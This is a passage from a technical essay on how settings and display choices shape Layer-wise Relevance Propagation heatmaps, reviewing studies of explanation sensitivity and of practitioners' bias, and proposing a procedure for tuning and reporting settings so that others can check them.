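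The rules in the layers above can also reverse the sign of an input's relevance. If the neuron in the worked example counts against the class and has a relevance of −3, LRP-0 gives its inputs relevances of −3, 1 and −1, so the second input's relevance becomes positive. With alpha 1, beta 0 in the layer above, a neuron that only counts against the class gets no relevance, so it passes none to its inputs.

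Conservation limits the result only weakly. It fixes the sum of the relevances, so a map of a positive score can't be negative everywhere. But the whole score can still be assigned to any one pixel, and the map can contain huge positive and negative values that cancel. Epsilon and biases weaken even this limit, and a viewer can't check the sum by eye because plotting software usually rescales the colours.

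The network's activations limit which maps a practitioner can obtain. An inactive neuron contributes zero to the layer above, so LRP-0, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta all pass it no relevance. If none of the active neurons respond to a patch of sky, no value of gamma will put relevance there. There are also far fewer settings than pixels in a map. A search with one alpha per layer of VGG-16 varies 16 numbers, whereas a map of a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176, so the search can reach only a small fraction of the possible maps.

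A practitioner usually has a general description in mind, such as "mostly on the castle, without too much speckle", rather than one exact map. Many maps fit that description, and adjusting the settings may well produce some of them.

### Choices before, during and after the backward pass

The rules are only part of what a user can change. The table lists the choices in the order in which they come up.

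| Stage | Choice | Options in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Canonization | On or off |
| Before | Class to explain | The true class, the predicted class or any other |
| During | Rule and value in each layer | LRP-0, epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta, flat or box |
| During | Pooling layers, which keep the largest of several activations | All relevance to the largest, or shared among them |
| After | Merging the colour channels | Sum, squared positive values or largest absolute value |
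| After | Maps of other classes | Subtracted or not |
| After | Extreme values | Clipped or not |
| After | Colour scale | Range of values, and whether negative relevance appears |

Pahde and colleagues tested a gamma grid on VGG-13 that has 2,592 configurations, counting canonization. Combining these with three ways of merging channels, and with clipping and subtraction each on or off, gives 31,104 possible maps for one class in one photograph, though many would be nearly identical.

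A practitioner can choose a class that the network scores very low and still get a sensible-looking map. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "bookshop" that highlights shelves and individual books in a photograph, though the network gave that class a score of only 0.008. They present this as a strength because the method still finds the relevant context. But the colours show only where the relevance lies, so someone who sees only the map can't tell that the score was so low.

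The method used to merge the channels can determine which pixel looks most important. Suppose one pixel has relevances of 3, −3 and 0 in its red, green and blue channels, and another has 1, 1 and 1. Summing the channels gives 0 and 3, so the second pixel looks more important. Squaring the positive values and adding them gives 9 and 3, and taking the largest absolute value gives 3 and 1, so both of these methods favor the first pixel. Pahde and colleagues use all three methods in their experiments.

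Clipping and subtraction can produce pictures that no change of gamma would. In the earlier example of a network that recognizes horses by a watermark, alpha 1, beta 0 gives the watermark 2.25 and the two parts of the horse 0 and 0.75. No value of gamma or beta gives either part of the horse more positive relevance than the watermark. Suppose the watermark also raises the score for "donkey", because the same photographer took those pictures, and the donkey map is 2.25, 0.75 and 0 in the same order. Subtracting the average of the two maps from the horse map removes the watermark and leaves the two parts with −0.375 and 0.375. The new map correctly answers "why a horse and not a donkey?", but it would badly mislead someone who asked "why a horse?".

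Clipping has a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues clamp the top and bottom 1% of values in their combined maps to reduce the effect of outliers. In a 224 × 224 map, that is about 500 pixels at each end, more than the 400 in a 20 × 20 watermark. If each watermark pixel had ten times as much relevance as any pixel on the horse, the horse would appear at no more than a tenth of full colour without clamping. After clamping, the strongest pixels on the horse would be as red as the watermark.

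Display settings can also make maps look more alike than they are. If a program hides negative relevance and rescales the rest so that the strongest input gets full colour, the map for the worked neuron looks the same under every epsilon, gamma and beta. The first input gets full colour, the second gets none, and the third gets one-third of full colour.

Bermúdez Schettino concludes that the interpretation of a heatmap can "vary strongly" with the way it is visualized. The evidence is a single photograph of a castle, for which the plot settings affected the visibility of the oversized patches produced by the bare formula. Plot settings that make a map easier to read could therefore hide a numerical error. The thesis supports the claim that display matters, but it doesn't show how much, because it doesn't measure how readers' conclusions change.

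### Maps that differ and maps that barely do

The VGG-13 grid by Pahde and colleagues best illustrates how far LRP maps of one prediction can differ. They found a visibly different best map for each score, so a user can choose among several maps and cite a published score in support of each. The paper does not quantify the differences, and the worst maps it shows come from configurations that probably nobody would choose.

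Two other searches found much less variation. The best maps in Bermúdez Schettino's thesis looked almost the same under both removal orders and both presets. Zhang and colleagues tuned epsilon separately for faithfulness, sparseness and average sensitivity, and the resulting maps looked similar. The researchers attributed this to the stability of the epsilon rule.

Changing epsilon probably produces such similar maps because it can only scale down the relevance passed on by whole neurons relative to one another, whereas gamma and beta change how each neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. The alpha-beta maps from the same search varied more, which suggests that someone trying to steer a map would have more success with gamma or beta.

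Searches for different scores can end up at similar settings, but that is weak evidence that users can't pick the map they expect. A user who picks by eye can stop at any setting along the way, not just at a winner. Similar winners would be a safeguard only if users had to name a score before seeing any maps and then stay close to the best value of that score. Even then, the VGG-13 grid would allow more than one answer.

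### Averages that hide changes in single maps

The broadest test of how much explanations depend on arbitrary settings is Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, short for the sensitivity of attribution methods to hyperparameters. They covered seven methods:

- the plain gradient, input times gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients
- LIME
- sliding patch, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in the prediction
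- meaningful perturbation, which searches for the smallest blurred area that destroys the prediction

LRP wasn't among them. The closest method was input times gradient, which has no settings to vary. They describe it as an approximation of a family of LRP methods.

The study used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. Two were GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were versions of these trained to resist small disturbances of the image. For each method, the researchers changed one setting, compared the new map with the old one, and recomputed three accuracy scores. One score measured localization. The other two resemble pixel flipping, with deletion removing the most relevant pixels from the image and insertion adding them to a blank one.

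Some maps changed for reasons a user would not care about. LIME gave different maps when only the random seed changed. Sliding-patch maps depended on the size of the patch relative to the object. For a tennis ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. For a ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball barely changed the prediction.

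Bansal and colleagues measured how much a score varied for each photograph as the setting changed. With the two ordinary classifiers, the standard deviation of the localization score was on average about half its mean. Changing the sliding patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, yet the localization score varied by about 10% of its mean.

According to Bansal and colleagues, the usual averages over a dataset don't reflect this sensitivity. If a new seed raises the score by 0.2 on half the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average stays the same even though every map may have changed. Averages do, however, respond to settings that shift the scores of all images in the same direction. Changing the number of regions LIME divides the image into moved its average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

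Another of their results bears on the speckle that people try to remove from LRP maps. As they increased the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages, its maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the gradient map of a different network, the disturbance-resistant ResNet-50. Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals in the backward pass, raised the average similarity from 0.24 to 0.38. A cleaner map can therefore be less specific to the network it explains. High gamma also suppresses negative contributions, so the same could happen with LRP, but they didn't test it.

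Not all of this applies to LRP. It has no random seed, so the same network with the same settings always gives the same map for a given image. Gamma is more like the patch size than the seed. The searches over LRP settings report averages over images, and none reports how much a single photograph's score varies between settings. This matters because a practitioner usually picks a map for one photograph.

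Later work on other methods supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) examines the settings of explanation methods that rely on random sampling, across models that perform about equally well but work differently. It concludes that knowledge about one model doesn't necessarily transfer to another, which makes choosing default values "de facto impossible". More samples always made the results more stable, so increasing their number is at least safe, but neither raising nor lowering gamma is safe in the same way.

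The same problem appears in methods that trace a prediction to training examples instead of pixels. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that most methods were sensitive to some of their settings, and that one setting could change how much another mattered. Scores computed from a model trained for five passes through the data worked best for a small network on handwritten digits but did poorly for a larger network on photographs.

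### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Evidence about how practitioners behave comes mainly from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use methods such as LIME and SHAP. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, ranked features differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods weren't comparable.

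From the interviews they derived six measures of disagreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between the top $k$ features of two explanations:

$$\mathrm{FA}=\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Feature agreement works just as well for comparing two settings of LRP. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, LRP-0 gives the inputs 1, 3 and 2, while alpha 1, beta 0 gives them 2.25, 2.4 and 1.35. LRP-0 ranks the second and third inputs highest, and alpha 1, beta 0 ranks the second and first highest. The two settings share one of their top two inputs, so feature agreement is 0.5. Most of the interviewed data scientists would call that a disagreement.

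Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The explanations were for a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with seven features such as age, race and number of prior offences. Participants had to assume that the network had correctly rated a defendant as high-risk. In 68% of responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever participants saw any disagreement, the researchers asked them which explanation they would rely on and why.

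Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in itself, because of its theory, its stability or how recent it was (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

The 32% is the closest thing to a measurement of people choosing the explanation they expected. One participant objected that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". That judgement draws on the participant's beliefs about defendants or classifiers in general, so it can't show what this particular network used. If the network had learned something strange, an accurate explanation would have looked wrong.

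Choosing a method on theoretical grounds isn't much safer. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, 66.7% of the time and input times gradient 7.0% of the time, and many justified their choice without mentioning the explanation they were shown. Still, a fixed preference at least prevents a user from switching methods to suit each case.

The study also asked how participants handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered the problem, seven (50%) relied on personal rules of thumb, five (36%) had no way of resolving it, and two (14%) proposed measuring faithfulness. The study's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

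LRP wasn't one of the six methods, and participants chose between finished explanations without being able to adjust a setting and look again. The results probably understate the risk with LRP, because a user has many more maps to choose from and can defend every one as the output of the same respected method. But people who know LRP well may be more careful than the participants were.

### Evidence of picking by expectation in LRP

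*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its researchers considered an explanation good when it highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves, which they call explanation confirmation bias. Before running their study, they had tried to judge explanations of a language model's answers, generated with Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP. These were informal judgements by a few people, who were rating maps, not choosing settings.

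Early users of LRP said they chose rules partly because the heatmaps looked good, but they were choosing them for general use. A preset fixed years ago on other photographs can't have been tailored to what today's user expects of one image, even if its author chose it by eye. The risk of producing an expected map is greater when users adjust the settings while looking at the image and report only the last attempt.

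Expectations also shape how people read a map after they have chosen it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed the use of such maps in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to play video games by trial and error. According to one published interpretation, a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The survey objects that no experiment could show such a reading to be false. A user with a firm expectation may therefore not need to adjust gamma, because they can read that expectation into an ambiguous map.

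The choice of map affects other people too. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, reports that people tend to infer that a system is correct when its map highlights informative areas. Maps can also lead them to accept wrong predictions, and in one case medical experts saw problems in normal images. A map that someone chose because it highlights the castle or the tumour is the kind that makes the next viewer trust the prediction.

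These studies make it likely that people sometimes choose LRP maps because they match what they expect. None of the studies shows how often this happens, or how much the chosen map differs from the one a fixed preset would have given.

### Changing the model to change the map

A person can control the map far more by changing the network than by choosing among 16 values of alpha, because the network has millions of weights. The wrapper that raised explanation scores for text classifiers is an example. Krishna and colleagues cite work showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to deliberate attacks and to "fair washing", which means making a biased model look fair.

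Changing a model to get different explanations needn't be dishonest. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) openly describes training a different model so that explanation methods agree about it, which lets the developer control how much they disagree. The methods could still agree on the same mistake, so their agreement wouldn't show that any of them is right.

Canonization is a borderline case because it rewrites the model's weights, but it doesn't change the function the model computes, so turning it on or off still counts as choosing among maps.

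The two practices require different checks. To detect a changed model, an auditor needs the original weights or some record of how the developer trained it. When somebody has only picked a map, the network is unchanged and the map is a genuine output of LRP at the chosen settings. Anyone with the same network and settings can reproduce the map exactly, so reproducing it doesn't reveal the selection. For that, an auditor needs a list of the other maps that the user looked at and rejected.

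## How can settings be chosen and reported so that others can check them?

An auditor can see which maps a user rejected only if the user kept a record. Keeping one is easiest when the user fixes a procedure before drawing the first map. The steps below are ordinary practice in machine learning, and they address the problems in the earlier searches: missing held-out images and baselines, and a best value at the end of the grid.

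### A procedure for tuning

1. Write down the score and all its settings before looking at any map. For pixel flipping, these include the removal order, the patch size, the replacement, the number of steps and the way of merging colour channels. The record should also name the class to explain and state whether the network is canonized. Any of these can change which setting wins, so someone who picks them after seeing the maps can steer the result without touching gamma.

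2. Split the images into a tuning set and a held-out set, both covering many classes. On ImageNet, a user could tune on one photograph from each of 500 classes and hold out photographs from the other 500. Scores differ between classes, so held-out images of the same classes would not show whether the settings work on new kinds of object.

3. Score the published presets on both sets. The tutorial preset, LRP-0 and alpha 1, beta 0 make a sensible minimum. They add three settings to a search that may test hundreds, and they show how much the search gained over copying values from an earlier paper.

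4. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and continue until the score falls or levels off. Sometimes it never falls. Gamma without limit is the same as alpha 1, beta 0, so if the score keeps rising with gamma, the user should test that rule directly.

5. Run a check that the search did not optimize, such as the random logit test, with a pass mark fixed in step 1. One possible mark is the tutorial preset's own result. If the winner fails, the user takes the best setting that passes.

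6. Report the settings that came close to winning. A simple definition is every setting whose average score lies within one standard error of the winner's, with the error computed from the differences on each image. The user then gives the range of their scores and measures how much their maps differ, for example by the share of the top 10% of patches that two maps have in common. If the maps are nearly the same, the exact winner hardly matters. If some highlight the castle and others the sky, the score can't settle what the network used.

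The held-out images are used only after the settings are final. Publishing the full table of settings and their tuning scores takes little extra work, since the search has already computed the scores, and it lets the auditor see which settings were rejected.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The numbers in this example are invented. A user compares six settings with a published preset by their average AOPC, where higher is better. Each average has a standard error of 0.02 on the 50 tuning images and 0.004 on the 1,250 held-out images. The true AOPC, which the user never sees, is the average over an unlimited supply of images.

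| Setting | True AOPC | Tuning images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.401 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.41 | not scored |
| B | 0.40 | 0.38 | not scored |
| C | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.398 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.41 | not scored |
| E | 0.40 | 0.39 | not scored |
| F | 0.40 | 0.42 | not scored |

Setting C scores highest on the 50 tuning images, 0.03 above the preset, but the gain disappears on the held-out images. C was never better than the preset. The search picked it because the tuning images happened to suit it. The preset's score doesn't drop in the same way, because nobody chose the preset for its result on the tuning images.

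The inflation grows with the number of settings tried. If all settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of six scores on average 1.3 standard errors too high, which is 0.025 here. The best of 100 scores 2.5 standard errors too high (0.05), and the best of 1,296, the size of the gamma grid on VGG-13, about 3.3 (0.07). Real searches inflate the score less because their settings are scored on the same images. Using 200 tuning images instead of 50 would halve the inflation.

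The search also missed D, the only setting that really was better. Scoring all six settings on the held-out images would probably have revealed this, but choosing D from those scores would turn the held-out images into tuning images. The user would then need a third set to measure D fairly.

### Tuning the rivals with the same effort

When a tuned method is compared with an untuned one, the difference in their scores partly reflects the tuning. In the synthetic scenes of Arras and colleagues, for example, Integrated Gradients did well only with a suitable starting image. Tuning LRP while leaving Integrated Gradients at its default would have given LRP a lead that came largely from that default.

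Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method with 200 trials of the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a form of Bayesian optimization. It divides the settings tried so far into a better and a worse group, then tries values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. They optimized the Earth Mover's Distance between the absolute relevances and the known mask. This distance measures how much relevance would have to move, and how far, to lie entirely on the mask, divided by the largest distance between two pixels. They repeated the search for each combination of shape pattern, noise type, signal strength and classifier. One run took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores, and they checked that the results stopped improving after 100 to 150 trials.

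The same number of trials didn't give every method the same chance to improve:

- PatternLocal, their own method, had four tuned values. It starts from LIME's linear model and uses the training data to remove suppressor variables.
- LIME had one, the width of the neighbourhood around the image.
- Integrated Gradients had two, the number of steps along the path and the numerical scheme for adding them up.
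- GradientShap, a related method that averages over random starting points, had two, the number of samples and the amount of noise.
- The plain gradient, Guided Backprop, DeepLIFT and two edge detectors had none.

Both values for Integrated Gradients control only how accurately the program computes the sum along the path. The search left out the starting image, which mattered so much to Arras and colleagues. A fair comparison therefore needs the same effort in deciding what to tune for each method, as well as the same number of trials.

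On the benchmark of block shapes in noise, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two harder patterns. But when the shapes moved and rotated in correlated noise, the untuned edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines.

They also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the Earth Mover's Distance and the share of relevance outside the lesions, and lower is better for both. PatternLocal and LIME worked on superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels.

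| Method | Distance, all relevance | Distance, only values above 0.9 | Outside the lesions, all relevance | Outside the lesions, only values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When all relevance is counted, PatternLocal scores worse on distance than an edge detector, but it ranks first when only values above 0.9 are kept. Gjølbye and colleagues call the thresholded version the more realistic test, since people often look only at the most important superpixels. That is a fair reason, but they give it right after the unfavourable ranking, and the search didn't optimize the thresholded score. Even with the threshold, Integrated Gradients puts less relevance outside the lesions, although its results vary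 greatly between scans. Their conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks therefore depends on a choice that step 1 of the procedure would have fixed in advance.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their survey by proposing a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, though they do not present it as an agreed standard. They wrote it for all methods that divide a prediction among inputs, so some items matter little for LRP.

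| Item | What authors should state | What it covers in an LRP study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and explained output | The class, and whether its score is a raw score or a probability |
| 2 | Features and display | Merging of colour channels, clipping and colour scale |
| 3 | Baseline | Little; the pixel bounds of the box rule come closest |
| 4 | Meaning of an absent feature | Nothing in the map itself, but the replacement in pixel flipping |
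| 5 | Path or sampling strategy | Nothing |
| 6 | Formal properties that hold | Whether epsilon or biases absorb relevance |
| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | Nothing in the map, but the seed of a random search |
| 8 | Result of a randomization test | Whether the map depends on the trained weights |
| 9 | A faithfulness score and a stability score | The score behind the tuning, and one it did not use |
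| 10 | Known failures that may apply | For example, maps that ignore the class under positive-only rules |

None of the checklist's ten items covers the propagation rule, even though Sarpong and Commey list the conservation rule, their name for how a method like LRP passes relevance back, among the five choices that define an attribution method. The checklist's stated aim is to let others reproduce a result, but researchers could complete it for an LRP map without reporting a setting that others would need, such as a gamma of 0.25.

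Item 9 also allows scores to come from the same images used to tune the settings. One of the two worked examples, for Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, includes an insertion score of 0.74. This score measures how the prediction recovers as pixels are restored to an empty image. The example doesn't specify the empty image, although Sarpong and Commey warn that the score depends strongly on it.

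An LRP study therefore needs at least two more entries. The first would list the rule and its values for each layer by name, along with canonization, the treatment of biases and pooling layers, and how the software scales epsilon. The second would describe the search by giving the range of each setting, the number of settings tried, the score, the images, and the held-out results for the best-scoring settings and the presets. A user who chose the settings by eye should report that in the second entry, with the number of maps they looked at.

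Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if researchers hide the baseline or present the result as the only correct one. By the same reasoning, two maps made with different gammas can both be legitimate if readers know which gamma produced each map.

### Rules that choose their own values

Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of settings by computing them from the network's activations or removing them from the formula. The table compares three such rules with LRP-0 on the near-cancelling neuron from earlier, which has contributions of 3, −1 and −1.9 and a relevance of 1. The results for the activity-based rule are based on an assumed value of 3 for the most active neuron in the layer.

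| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30 | −10 | −19 |
| Adaptive beta, capped at 3 | 4 | −1.03 | −1.97 |
| Relative LRP | 1 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| Activity-based alpha and beta | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

**Adaptive beta.** Binder and colleagues get their separate beta for each neuron from the sum of its positive contributions, $P$, and the size of its negative ones, $N$:

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}=\frac{N}{P}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\beta=\frac{N}{P-N}$$

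The cap of 3 makes the rule differ from LRP-0 once $N$ exceeds three quarters of $P$, and it keeps the relevances of the neuron in the table small. The published solution has $P+N$ in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the equation on the left. Beta could then never exceed 1 and the cap would have no effect, so the code probably used $P-N$.

Their occlusion tests included the rule, but they don't discuss its result separately from the results of the other LRP versions. A user still has to choose the cap and the layers that use the rule. Neurons that are active only because of a positive bias also need special treatment. For example, with contributions of 3 and −4 and a bias of 2, the formula gives a beta of −4, which the cap doesn't change. The input that raised the activation then gets negative relevance, and the input that lowered it gets positive relevance.

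**Relative LRP.** The variant from Nyiri and Gibaru that has nothing to tune divides by a neuron's number of inputs, $M_k$:

$$R_j\propto\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{M_k}\,R_k$$

Relative LRP was tested by keeping only the highest-ranked inputs of an image, blacking out the rest and measuring the network's accuracy. On photographs of cats and dogs, with 15% of the inputs kept, accuracy was 0.81 with Relative LRP and 0.62 with the next best rule. But the other rules were used at common values such as gamma 0.25 and epsilon 0.01, without tuning, and none of them was a composite.

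Relative LRP is close to the epsilon rule with a very large epsilon. When epsilon is much larger than the total contribution to any neuron, the epsilon rule divides all contributions in a layer by practically the same number. Apart from the effects of biases and image borders, this produces the Relative LRP map up to a constant factor. Relative LRP's advantage over epsilon 0.01 may therefore be the advantage of a huge epsilon over a tiny one, which a search over epsilon could have found.

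Relative LRP also depends on how the network's weights are scaled between layers. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, it gives the inputs relevance in the proportion 1 : 3 : 2, the same as LRP-0. Multiplying the weights into the first neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output and the LRP-0 map unchanged. The Relative LRP proportions become 28 : −6 : 11, so the input that ranked last now ranks first.

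The user still has to decide whether to rank inputs by signed or absolute relevance. On the cats and dogs data, absolute values gave lower accuracy when few inputs were kept. For networks with skip connections, the user also has to add a normalization of the two paths, since the maps show artefacts without it. This normalization reintroduces division by a sum that can be small.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, set each neuron's alpha to its value divided by the largest value in its layer. Beta is 1 minus alpha, in the convention where beta carries its own sign. A neuron at three quarters of its layer's maximum passes 75% of its relevance to the inputs that raised its activation and 25% to those that lowered it.

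In a ReLU network both shares are positive, so inputs that contributed negatively to a neuron get positive relevance from it. In the table, the barely active neuron gives 97% of its relevance to the two inputs with negative contributions. A reader who takes red pixels as evidence for the class would misread such a map.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative, the rule had the highest faithfulness score of the rules tested, measured as the area between the two pixel-flipping curves. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri also compared relevance on the heads and bodies of animals in 200 photographs. The head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body under both this rule and alpha 1, beta 0, so the neuron-by-neuron weights made little difference at that scale.

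Dividing by the layer's maximum is also a choice, and a single very active neuron lowers alpha for all the others. Gibaru and Nyiri derive the common LRP rules from one optimization problem, in which "the rules become the choice of a reference" for how relevance should flow. As with deep Taylor decomposition, the derivation replaces one choice with another. In ReLU networks, the new rule also passes back only non-negative shares, which tends to make maps for different classes converge, so it would be sensible to run the random logit test before adopting the rule there.
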